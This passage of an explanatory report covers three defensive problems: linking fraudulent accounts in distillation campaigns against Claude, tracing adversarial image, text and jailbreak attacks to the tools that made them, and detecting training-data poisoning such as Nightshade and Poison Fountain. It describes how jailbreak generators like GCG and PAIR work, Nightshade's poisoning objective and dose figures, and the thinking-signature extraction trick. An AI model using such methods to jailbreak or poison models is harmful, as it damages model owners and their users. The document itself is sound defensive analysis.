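Real operators try to avoid sharing a card so widely. The first pool in the Alibaba case used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and proxies on household connections. If the operator in the example uses each card for only ten accounts, a search starting from one account now finds nine of the operator's other accounts and about ten unrelated ones, and the card's weight falls from 5 to just under 3.

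The browser version is now useful because all nine of the operator's accounts share it, while only about two of the ten unrelated accounts do. Filtering by it leaves nine correct matches and about two wrong ones. A common attribute can help considerably once a rare one has shortened the list. The defender can then look for attributes that connect one card's accounts to another's, such as an unusual mail domain that appears on accounts with 30 different cards.

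Prompts and timing can supply further attributes to compare. An odd 60-word instruction shared by two accounts is strong evidence of a link, while a shared ordinary sentence adds little. One shared pause in traffic also means little, because most accounts are silent at any given moment. But if two busy accounts stop and restart in the same minute on several separate days, coincidence is unlikely.

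Anthropic's September report also describes a nearly unique trace that could link accounts, although the company doesn't say it used the trace this way. Instead of its raw reasoning, Claude returns a reference to it, called a thinking signature. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into text. If a provider recorded which account received each reference, it could link that account to any other account that sent the reference back. A customer who moved a conversation between two accounts would produce the same link, so the defender should still look for repeated links.

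The last step is to use the lines to group the accounts. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of lines connects them. This finds operators who use the same card for some accounts and the same mail domain for others, but one wrong line can join two large groups.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts and a language school has given accounts to 1,000 students. There are a million possible pairs with one account from each group. Even if the defender wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one false link between the groups. With one such link, the simple rule would treat the students as part of the attack.

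Community detection, a family of methods for dividing up graphs, reduces this risk by looking for sets of points with many more lines inside the set than leading out of it. A single line between the operator and the school would not put them in the same set. These methods help less when the wrong lines share a cause, because there may then be thousands of them.

### How unrelated accounts come to look linked

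Adding the weights can greatly exaggerate the evidence when attributes depend on each other. For example, two employees of an engineering firm might both pay with the company card and connect through the firm's only internet address. If an unrelated account has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing the card and the same chance of sharing the address, the two weights add up to 10, as if the odds against coincidence were ten billion to one. But the employees share both because they work for the same firm, so the address adds almost no evidence once the defender has counted the card.

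The employees' accounts are linked because the same firm pays for both, but this does not show that the firm is running an extraction campaign. If the IT department has set up the laptops identically, the matching device details will make the misleading evidence look stronger. A defender can reduce the problem by treating attributes with a common cause as one, or by measuring how often the whole combination occurs among customers whose identity is already known.

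The weight given to a shared attribute should also depend on its particular value. Three people may share a household's internet address, while a mobile network can put thousands of customers behind one address. A payment card that appears on ten accounts is much stronger evidence that two of them have the same user than a reseller's card that appears on 8,000. Shared timing can mislead too, because an outage at a large cloud company may cause thousands of unrelated applications to stop and restart together.

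Resellers create a harder problem because one account can have many users. Anthropic describes an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. Its operator logged in through proxies also used by an account farm that Anthropic had banned. The account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them wrote the application in about an hour. The shared proxies linked the account to its operator but did not identify that customer.

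Several parties can share a pool of accounts, even in the largest campaigns. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the 20,000-account network in February's report mixed extraction with unrelated customers' traffic. A defender who attributed a whole pool to one developer would count other people's requests as that developer's.

To avoid this, the defender has to group the requests as well as the accounts. Suppose a pool sends a million requests in a day, and 600,000 contain the same added instruction. The defender can reasonably attribute those 600,000 to one extraction program. The other 400,000 might come from the company behind that program, a competitor that uses the same reseller, or students who cannot buy access where they live. Anthropic publishes a total for each of five developers, but doesn't explain how it divided the traffic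 in shared pools.

### From a group of accounts to a named company

Links between accounts show that somebody is coordinating them, but identifying the organisation that benefits takes other evidence. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

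The metadata is probably the strongest of this evidence. Anthropic says it led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, but doesn't say which details matched. A file path in a coding request, for example, can contain a username. That would tie the request to a person but wouldn't necessarily show that their employer had ordered the whole campaign. Many requests from several employees, all containing the same extraction instructions, would be much harder to explain as private use.

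In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. This is weaker evidence because AI companies release models so often that a long campaign is likely to coincide with some company's launch. The switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours shows that the operators were well organised but does not identify them.

Outsiders can assess these kinds of evidence only in general terms, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the developers it accuses and used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

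The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter. It also had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, before that newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might decline to comment on a true accusation or on a false one that it expects to contest.

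Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, who called distillation a widely used compression technique and said the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself. Tian's point that distillation is widely used does not answer the central allegation, because Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate but objects to the fraudulent accounts and unauthorised copying.

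China's Ministry of Commerce replied more fully after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, and that some already lead the world.

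The complaint about evidence is partly justified while the account records remain private. The argument about release dates is weaker, because a short interval between two releases doesn't rule out copying. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, an operator could collect 30 million exchanges in ten days. Even if copying were proved, it would not necessarily explain most of a model's ability. Xataka notes that some experts think distillation alone cannot explain how quickly Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek have improved.

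Fortune (2026) framed the February dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. A later Reuters investigation provides evidence about industry practice from public documents instead of Anthropic's logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 scientific papers, patents, government documents and company materials, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. One of the papers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024, described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating and processing them into 10,750 examples, and using those to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Another, from April 2025, showed that Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages.

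These papers make the general accusation more plausible, since they show that Chinese researchers openly trained models on the answers of American models. They don't confirm the particular campaigns. The Shanghai project used about ten thousand examples, compared with more than 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba case, and it copied an OpenAI model. A published paper also gives no reason to suspect a network of fake accounts.

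The US government supports the companies' claims. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory saying that Chinese companies had made such campaigns the core of their development strategy, CyberScoop reports. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and involved Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

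The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Anthropic's September report covers the first five, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime, but not StepFun. The agencies may have intelligence that no company has, but Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the two lists are not fully independent.

Confirmation from China would be more persuasive, because its government has dismissed American accusations of distillation. The Information reported that Chinese authorities had opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged forwarding of users' data to Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*. The opening of an investigation does not establish that the forwarding happened.

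### Missing error rates

Neither of Anthropic's reports says how many accounts Anthropic linked by mistake. "High confidence" refers to the attribution of a campaign to a company, which could be correct even if some of the banned accounts belonged to other people. Checking a random sample of the linked accounts another way, such as by contacting their owners, would give a useful estimate. Checking only the accounts with the strongest links would make the method look more accurate than it is.

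The share of bans that a company reverses on appeal would also roughly indicate how often it bans the wrong customers. It would miss wrongly banned customers who left without appealing, and it could include rightly banned operators who appealed convincingly.

Xataka reports that Anthropic says it blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Accounts were blocked for many reasons, so the total doesn't measure how accurately they were linked. At this scale, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 11,400 accounts blocked by mistake.

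Xataka also criticises a detection system that Anthropic introduced unannounced in March. The system looked for Chinese time zones, proxies and internet domains connected with Chinese AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew it after a researcher discovered it. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so a Chinese time zone is somewhat relevant, but genuine customers can have one too, as in the Kiro-account-manager example. Even together, a time zone and a proxy are weak evidence that two accounts have the same operator. They are useful mainly for checking accounts that a rarer attribute has already linked.

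## Working back from an attack sample to the tool that made it

When an attacker leaves no account records, a defender may have only the attack itself, such as an altered photograph that got past a classifier. Tool attribution means inferring from such a sample which tool and settings produced it. With some methods, the defender can also infer which model the attacker built the sample against. Most published work deals with images, and the researchers generally made the attacks themselves with public software.

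### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme around 2020. According to DARPA's *RED*, the programme aims to automatically identify the "toolchains" behind attacks on machine-learning systems and behind falsified images, video, audio and text. For an altered image, the toolchain would include the algorithm, its settings and the model the attacker used. DARPA reasons that recovering the tools may help identify the adversary.

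The programme also planned scalable databases of toolchains, which would let an analyst compare a new sample with earlier ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *RED* (2022) repeats both aims and names Bruce Draper as project lead. It is unclear how far work on the databases got, but DARPA funded a dataset that could contribute to one, *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022). *TCAB* contains 1.5 million altered texts, each labelled with the algorithm that made it, and was published with code for adding new attacks.

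### Traces in the pixels

An attack on an image classifier usually adds a small perturbation to the image. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Different attack algorithms produce different perturbations. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step, raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, so its changes are less uniform. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest change that will alter the label. Square searches at random, without computing a gradient.

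A defender who had the original picture could subtract it from the attack sample to see the perturbation. Without it, the defender has to find traces of the perturbation another way. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) tried two techniques from image forensics in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*.

One is a Laplacian filter, which adds up a pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. In a smooth area such as a clear sky the result is close to zero, so the filter leaves mainly edges and noise. The other is a co-occurrence table, which counts pairs of neighbouring values:

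C(i, j) = number of places where a pixel of value i has a pixel of value j to its right

Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph are usually similar, so most of the counts lie near the diagonal of the table, where i and j are close. Attack noise makes neighbours less alike and spreads the counts out. Goebel's team made six tables, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels.

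A neural network then sorted each picture into one of 13 classes. One class was for untouched pictures, and the other 12 combined six versions of FGSM and PGD with two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet50. To name only the algorithm, the method adds up the scores of all the classes that used it. To estimate a setting, such as the size of each step, it takes a weighted average:

P = Σ Pᵢyᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the setting used in class i and yᵢ is the network's score for that class. If the class with step size 1 scores 0.3 and the class with step size 3 scores 0.6, the estimate is (0.3 + 1.8) / 0.9, or about 2.3.

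The co-occurrence method scored 97.8% at classifying pictures as untouched, FGSM or PGD, where guessing would score about 33%. It was much worse at identifying the victim model. It mistook 75% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 for FGSM attacks at the same setting on ResNet50.

The same method wrongly flagged 5.9% of untouched pictures as attacks. On a service where one picture in a thousand is an attack, that would mean about 59 false alarms for every real attack. Attribution is therefore only worth attempting on pictures already suspected on other evidence.

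Estimates of step size were better than a constant guess, but estimates of the number of steps may not have been. The typical error for step size was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.8 for always guessing the middle value. For the number of steps, the best method had a typical error of 3.4. Always guessing 12, the middle of the three values tested, would have given 3.3 if the values were equally common.

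Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, estimated the perturbation before classifying it. Their method has three steps:

1. Compress the suspicious picture with JPEG, which discards fine detail and with it much of the perturbation.
2. Subtract the compressed picture from the one that arrived. What remains is a rough estimate of the perturbation, mixed with some genuine detail.
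3. Give this estimate to a neural network trained on estimates from known attacks.

The network chose among 17 classes: four attacks at four strengths each, plus one that places a conspicuous patch on the picture. It was right 85% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 99.4% when it was given the true perturbation, but only 55% when it was given the altered pictures alone. The perturbation therefore identifies the tool almost perfectly, and most of the difficulty is in recovering it.

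Weak attacks caused the most attribution errors. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more closely spaced strengths of one PGD variant, accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. All their attacks targeted a single undefended model, so the results may not carry over to attacks on other models.

### Which model the attacker used

An attack computed from gradients depends on the model that supplied them. That model may be a substitute and not the defender's own. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to identify it from the altered pictures. They trained 135 classifiers that differed in architecture and in three finer traits:

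- kernel size, the width of the patch of pixels that the network examines at a time
- activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input
- weight sparsity, the share of parameters set to zero

They then attacked these classifiers with seven algorithms and trained two networks to work backwards from the attacked pictures. The first estimates the perturbation by removing noise from the picture, and the second predicts the classifier's traits from that estimate. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) had developed the denoising step and argued that a good estimate must also reproduce the attack's effect on the classifier's prediction.

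The main test kept the architecture fixed and gave each trait three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Average accuracy was 94% for FGSM, 83% for a version of PGD, 64% for C&W, 59% for NES, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and 44% for Square. Using the true perturbation still gave only 44% for Square, because a random search depends so little on the model. For C&W, it gave 97%, so the perturbation contained the information but the first network lost much of it.

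Yao and colleagues also tested attacks built on one model and used against another. Attacks that worked well on other models were harder to trace to their source, because models easily fooled by the same picture tend to have similar gradients. This is a problem for defenders, since an attacker who relies on a substitute model will want an attack that transfers well.

A monograph by Yao, Guo and colleagues brings this research together with similar work on inferring properties of an image generator from the images it generates.

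### Three known tools and a fourth

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a MITRE study, trained a classifier to tell C&W, DeepFool and FGSM attacks apart. On small colour pictures altered to fool ResNet50, the classifier correctly identified 57% of the C&W attacks, 78% of the DeepFool attacks and 99% of the FGSM attacks. The table below applies those rates to 100 pictures from each tool, but how it splits the errors among the wrong answers is invented.

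| True tool | Named C&W | Named DeepFool | Named FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| DeepFool | 21 | 78 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0 | 1 | 99 |

Of the classifier's 300 answers, 234 (78%) are right. But an analyst who receives a single answer needs to know how often that particular answer is right, which means reading down a column. Of the 101 FGSM answers, 99 (98%) are right, compared with 78 of the 121 DeepFool answers (64%). An FGSM answer is therefore much more reliable than a DeepFool answer.

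Now suppose that 100 pictures made with PGD arrive. The classifier has no class for PGD, so it must assign each picture one of its three existing labels. PGD repeats the kind of step that FGSM takes once, so suppose the classifier labels 80 of the pictures FGSM, 15 DeepFool and 5 C&W. Overall accuracy falls to 234 out of 400, or 59%. The FGSM label, which was almost always correct before, is now correct only 99 times out of 181, and the analyst cannot detect the change from the classifier's answers.

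A defender who confuses FGSM with PGD still learns that the attack used the victim model's gradients. Yao and colleagues found similar families when they trained on one algorithm and tested on another. Their trait predictions carried over best between attacks with the same kind of limit on the perturbation, and between NES and another attack that estimates gradients from the model's answers. Training on several algorithms improved the results for all of them except Square. When the evidence is weak, a defender could report only the family.

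The classifier could also answer "unknown" when no class scores highly. Dotter's team recommended an "unknown" class but didn't include one. But if a threshold caught 60 of the 100 PGD pictures and also rejected 45 of the 300 from known tools, the analyst would lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

### Compressed pictures and combined attacks

Nicholson and Emanuele's method needs the perturbation to be intact when the defender compresses the picture. If a website has already compressed the upload, much of the perturbation may be gone, and compressing the picture again will remove little more. Accuracy would probably fall, but they did not measure by how much.

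Compression can also ruin the attack, since the model will often label a picture correctly once the perturbation is gone. But some attacks survive JPEG, as Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge, and what remains of the perturbation might not resemble the examples in the training data. A defender who may want to attribute an attack later should store suspicious uploads before resizing or compressing them.

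Dotter and colleagues expected that identifying the victim model would fail if an attacker used several models at once, because one picture would contain traces of them all, but they did not test this. Yao's group tested AutoAttack, a public bundle of several algorithms. After training on AutoAttack's own output, they predicted the victim model's traits with 87% to 91% accuracy. A defender can therefore treat a well-known bundle as one more tool, but a private combination is harder because the defender has no examples to train on.

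### Altered text and jailbreak prompts

Attacks on text classifiers leave traces that a person can sometimes see. In one of Asthana's examples, three algorithms altered the sentence "the acting is amateurish" to make a negative film review seem positive. One changed "amateurish" to "amateirish", another to "aateurish", and the third to "enthusiastic", which reversed the meaning.

To identify the attack algorithm, Asthana and colleagues combined a language model's representation of the text with simpler measurements, such as punctuation, unusual characters and awkward phrasing. They also recorded how the attacked classifier responded to the text, including its internal values. Adding this information consistently improved the results, so the owner of the attacked model has an advantage over an outside investigator who has only the text.

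The studies used different data and different lists of candidates, so each accuracy figure is best compared with the chance level beside it.

| Study | Data | Candidates | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | Small colour pictures | 3 algorithms | 50–78% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3 algorithms | 66–100% | 33% |
| Goebel and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 12 attack versions and untouched pictures | 77–93% | 8% |
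| Nicholson and Emanuele | Photographs from ten ImageNet classes | 17 attack versions | 85% | 6% |
| Yao and colleagues | Small colour pictures | 3 values for each trait of the victim model | 42–94% | 33% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Reviews, tweets and online comments | 11 algorithms and unaltered text | 57–80% | 8% |

Most of these results identify an algorithm rather than the specific program that ran it. Asthana's team merged TextBugger attacks from two toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, into one class. Goebel's paper lists four public libraries from which anyone can get FGSM or PGD. Dotter's team hoped to find out whether different libraries leave different traces, but its experiments used only CleverHans.

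There seems to be little comparable work on jailbreak prompts. Researchers often test a defence against several jailbreak programs, but they rarely ask whether a prompt can be traced to the program that wrote it. Descriptions of the programs suggest that the output of some would be easy to recognise. GCG, for example, adds a string found by search to the end of a request, and in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) these strings still strongly activated the model's internal refusal process. PAIR's prompts, which a language model writes and refines, often activated it only partly.

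*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes other programs whose outputs differ just as visibly. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts, and another method translates the request into a less common language. An analyst could probably tell a translated request from a GCG string at a glance.

PAIR and a program called TAP would be much harder to tell apart. Both refine candidate prompts automatically, but TAP explores several branches at once. This difference might be visible in the log of earlier attempts but not in the finished prompt. Attributing a jailbreak to a tool may therefore depend more on the sequence of queries than on the wording of the successful prompt.

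### Inferring what the attacker wanted

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, take a different approach that does not need a list of tools. They describe an attacker by three things: what the attacker believes about the defender's model (K), what changes the attacker can make (C), and what outcome the attacker wants (O). Their method searches for the combination whose best attacks would come closest to the ones the defender observed:

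minimise over K, C and O: Σᵢ ‖ aᵢ − a*(xᵢ; K, C, O) ‖

Here xᵢ is an original input, aᵢ is the change the defender observed, and a* is the change an attacker with those characteristics would choose.

For linear models, whose output is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, Choi's team proved that an attack alone cannot identify the attacker. For any attack and any assumption about two of the three characteristics, some value of the third would explain the attack. Suppose a spammer changes only the subject lines of emails. The spammer may believe that the filter ignores the body, or may have software that can edit only subject lines. The emails would be identical in both cases, but only a spammer with software that can edit the body could start doing so as soon as the filter changed.

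In the experiments too, the method reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often got the attacker wrong. Choi's team scored recovery so that 1 means a perfect answer and 0 means no improvement on the starting guess, used here as the chance level. For linear models with 16 inputs, the score was 0.30 for the attacker's objective and 0.07 for their capabilities, even though the method had extra information about the capabilities.

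With slightly more complex polynomial models, both scores rose to nearly 1, because attacks on different inputs provided different evidence. Beliefs remained difficult to recover. In tests with 12 inputs, increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised their score only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

Inaccurate inferences about the attacker can still help the defender. Choi's team used the inferred attackers to train more resistant models, and in most tests these gained at least 89% of the benefit of knowing the true attacker. In one test on handwritten digits, the figure was 95% to 97%, even though the method had recovered almost nothing about the attacker's beliefs. But even perfect knowledge would have raised the probability assigned to the correct answer by only 0.065.

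The method also assumes that the defender has the original version of each altered input and knows the general form of the attacker. A factory might have a clean photograph of the same part, but a public service would rarely have the original of a stranger's upload. The models in these tests were also far simpler than a modern image classifier.

### What a defender can do with the name of a tool

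The most immediate use of identifying the tool is to decide where to look next. If the sample came from NES or Square, the defender should search the query log for a long series of similar pictures. If it came from a gradient-based tool, the attacker had a model's parameters. If the inferred traits of that model match the defender's private model, the defender should check who has opened the model file. A match with a popular public model is less alarming, because the attacker could have downloaded it legally.

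The defender can also retrain the classifier on similar attacks. Goebel and colleagues argue that knowing the attack's settings would make the retraining more accurate. A defender could skip attribution and train against every public attack, but Asthana's team notes that general defences often take a lot of resources or make the classifier less accurate. Attribution is most useful when one tool accounts for most of the attacks and the defender can concentrate on it.

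Yao's group tested a third response, changing the defender's model so that it no longer resembles the one used to make the attack. Unchanged, their classifier got none of the transferred attack pictures right. Changing the activation function raised its accuracy on them to 50%, and changing all three traits raised it to 66%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. A defender who switched to a different model at random might have done about as well, so this does not show that attribution was necessary. The attacker could also make new pictures using a model more like the replacement.

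Identifying the tool is only weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that the threat of attribution could deter attackers, but if the tool is a free library, anyone who can download it remains a suspect. Dotter and colleagues treat the tool as one indicator to combine with evidence about the attacker's intent and infrastructure.

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely suspects. One uses DeepFool in 80% of attacks, and each of the others uses it in 20%. Proof that a sample came from DeepFool raises the probability that the first suspect made it from 1% to about 4%. On the scale used earlier to link accounts, this evidence has a weight of 0.6, slightly less than a shared browser version. A classifier's answer would be weaker evidence, since in the three-tool example its DeepFool label was wrong about a third of the time.

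A rare tool would be better evidence of who carried out an attack. If only one group had a program, a reliable match would point strongly to that group. But a classifier can identify only the tools in its training data, and a private program is unlikely to be included until investigators have collected samples from earlier attacks that used it.

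## Finding what attack tools leave in training data and model files

Some attack tools produce a picture, a web page or a model file without ever querying the defender's model. The damage comes later, when somebody trains on it or opens it, so the defender has time to examine it first. The main difficulty is that a training set can contain hundreds of millions of items.

### How Nightshade alters a picture

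Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists run on their pictures before posting them. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns a wrong association, so it might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains that a small number of poisoned pictures can be enough because they only have to outweigh the clean pictures of one concept. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has 600 million captioned pictures, but more than 92% of its concepts each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions.

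The crudest way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. About 1,000 such pictures spoiled a concept in the team's tests, but a filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89% of them. Nightshade avoids the mismatch by keeping the caption accurate. It takes a real photograph of a dog and a generated picture of a cat, then looks for the change δ to the photograph that minimises:

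‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

Here x is the photograph, a is the cat picture, and F converts a picture into features, the numbers that an image generator learns from. The first term makes the photograph's features resemble those of the cat picture. The second, weighted by α, penalises any change above p, a limit on visibility. A model trained on the altered photograph learns something closer to a cat, even though a person still sees a dog.

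About 100 altered pictures were enough to make a model draw a concept wrongly, and the damage spread to related words such as "puppy". Poisoning 250 concepts in one model, with 100 pictures each, made all its images worse than those of an image generator from 2017.

These numbers come from small training runs. The team updated three large models with only 100,000 new pictures each, so 100 poisoned pictures made up 0.1% of the new data. On a smaller model, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the clean data and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. About 282,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic relate to "fantasy". At the same ratio, spoiling that concept in a model trained on the whole set would take about 5,600 poisoned pictures, which a large group of artists could produce but is probably too many for one.

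Shan and colleagues also tried to filter out Nightshade's pictures, but none of the filters worked well. One removed the pictures that were hardest for a clean model to learn. It caught 47% of the poison while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures, and the 159 of 300 poisoned pictures that remained were enough for the attack to succeed. The caption filter also caught only 47% of the poison. Watching for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept failed because the number of pictures per concept varies widely between ordinary samples. Two random samples from the same source differed by more than 30% for about a fifth of concepts. Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones didn't help, since the new captions often named the poisoned concept too.

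The 10% false positive rate alone would rule out the first two filters for most teams. In a dataset of a million pictures with 1,000 poisoned ones, either filter would discard 99,900 good pictures to remove 470 of the poisoned ones.

### How LightShed finds the alterations

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) got much better results by looking for traces of particular programs. Because Nightshade and similar tools are public, the researchers could run them and train a detector on clean and altered copies of the same pictures. The alterations differ from one picture to the next, but Foerster told Fast Company Middle East (*Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*) that "it's still the same process that is applied".

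Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the design. LightShed uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the whole picture, but LightShed's learns to suppress the subject and rebuild only the perturbation. LightShed then calculates the entropy of the rebuilt pattern:

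H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A blank pattern has an entropy of 0, and a pattern of four equally common values has an entropy of 2. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern to get a cleaned version.

LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones in testing. It might still flag some clean pictures in use, but a small error rate matters less here than when a company bans customers. If LightShed wrongly flagged one picture in 10,000, a team filtering LAION-Aesthetic would lose 60,000 of its 600 million pictures and would hardly notice the loss.

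A single trained LightShed model can recognise the output of several tools, including Glaze, which comes from the same Chicago group and disguises an artist's style. Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade are regular and closely follow the content of the picture, which may explain why one model can recognise both. They also found that applying the two tools one after the other made the alterations easier to detect. Tool makers could make the perturbations more random, but Fast Company Middle East reports that this might make the picture unrecognisable to people as well.

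Removing the alterations may be harder than detecting them. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested LightShed on pictures of cats altered with Mist, another protection tool, in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They trained an image generator on the cleaned pictures and asked people to compare the results with those from training on pictures that had never been altered. People preferred the results from the unaltered pictures in more than 85% of pairs, and the researchers concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist.

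In the same study, however, participants saw no significant difference between results from unaltered pictures and results from uncleaned Mist pictures. LightShed may therefore have damaged the pictures itself instead of leaving Mist's perturbation in place. This part of the study was small, with 15 participants, and the study did not measure how well LightShed detects Mist or cleans Nightshade's pictures.

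General-purpose image models did better at the same task, although they had no information about Mist. People rated the results from one of them as more cat-like than those from unaltered pictures. The model had probably partly redrawn the cats, which would be unacceptable for a dataset that must record real objects, such as photographs of factory parts.

### Who the adversary is

For a team that trains image generators, Nightshade is an attack tool because it corrupts a model through its training data. Shan and colleagues see the team as the adversary if it took the pictures without permission. They point out that artists otherwise have only opt-out lists and robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should avoid. Crawlers can ignore both, and artists can't reliably tell when they do.

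The Nightshade team says it aims to raise the cost of unlicensed training until "licensing images from their creators becomes a viable alternative" (*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines*, 2024). DailyAI reports that some critics compare the program to a cyberattack. Pleimling and colleagues reverse the usual roles, calling the person who protects a picture the defender and the person who removes the protection the attacker.

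The artists' argument is strongest against a company that ignores a clear refusal, because the company could avoid the harm by not using the pictures. It is weaker against a university that collects an altered picture in good faith after a fan has reposted it without its notice. People who use a poisoned model also get bad pictures, though they had no part in collecting the data.

A detector lets the training team choose whether to discard the altered pictures or clean them, though it can't settle this dispute. If the team discards them, the artists get what they asked for and the model is safe. Shan and colleagues would count that as a success, since Nightshade would then work as a "do not train" label. If the team cleans the pictures and trains on them, it overrides the artists' refusal and relies on the less certain removal step. Discarding them is the better choice unless the team has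 a licence, in which case it can ask the artist for the original.

LightShed's developers say they meant to warn artists, not to attack them. They informed the makers of the protection tools, and the project page offers the code only on request and for research. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, says Glaze and Nightshade have almost nine million downloads in total, so a training team is likely to come across their output.

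### Poisoned text for web crawlers

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, supplies poisoned text to anyone with a website. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that site owners hide the project's links in their pages for crawlers to follow. The links lead to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. In the project's statement, its members say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which is a more hostile aim than Nightshade's because paying for a licence wouldn't satisfy them.

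*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain alongside two older traps, Iocaine and Nepenthes. Nepenthes produces Markov text, in which a program picks each word based on the few words before it. It makes sense for a phrase or two but not for a paragraph, so an ordinary quality filter should catch much of it. Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter because it resembles technical documentation and source code in several languages. It also changes with every request, so removing exact duplicates wouldn't help.

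These sites can be easier to recognise by their behaviour than by their content. Poison Fountain returns generated text for every address, including the address for robots.txt. A crawler could therefore test a site by requesting a page with a long, meaningless name. Most websites would return an error, but Poison Fountain would return an article. Some legitimate sites also answer every request, so the crawler's operator should look for a second sign, such as endless links on a small site. Miasma, a program that serves Poison Fountain's text, deliberately adds links that lead back to itself.

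Some installations affect only crawlers that ignore robots.txt. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, marks its poisoned pages as off-limits in that file by default. A company that finds a lot of this poison should check whether its own crawler obeys the file.

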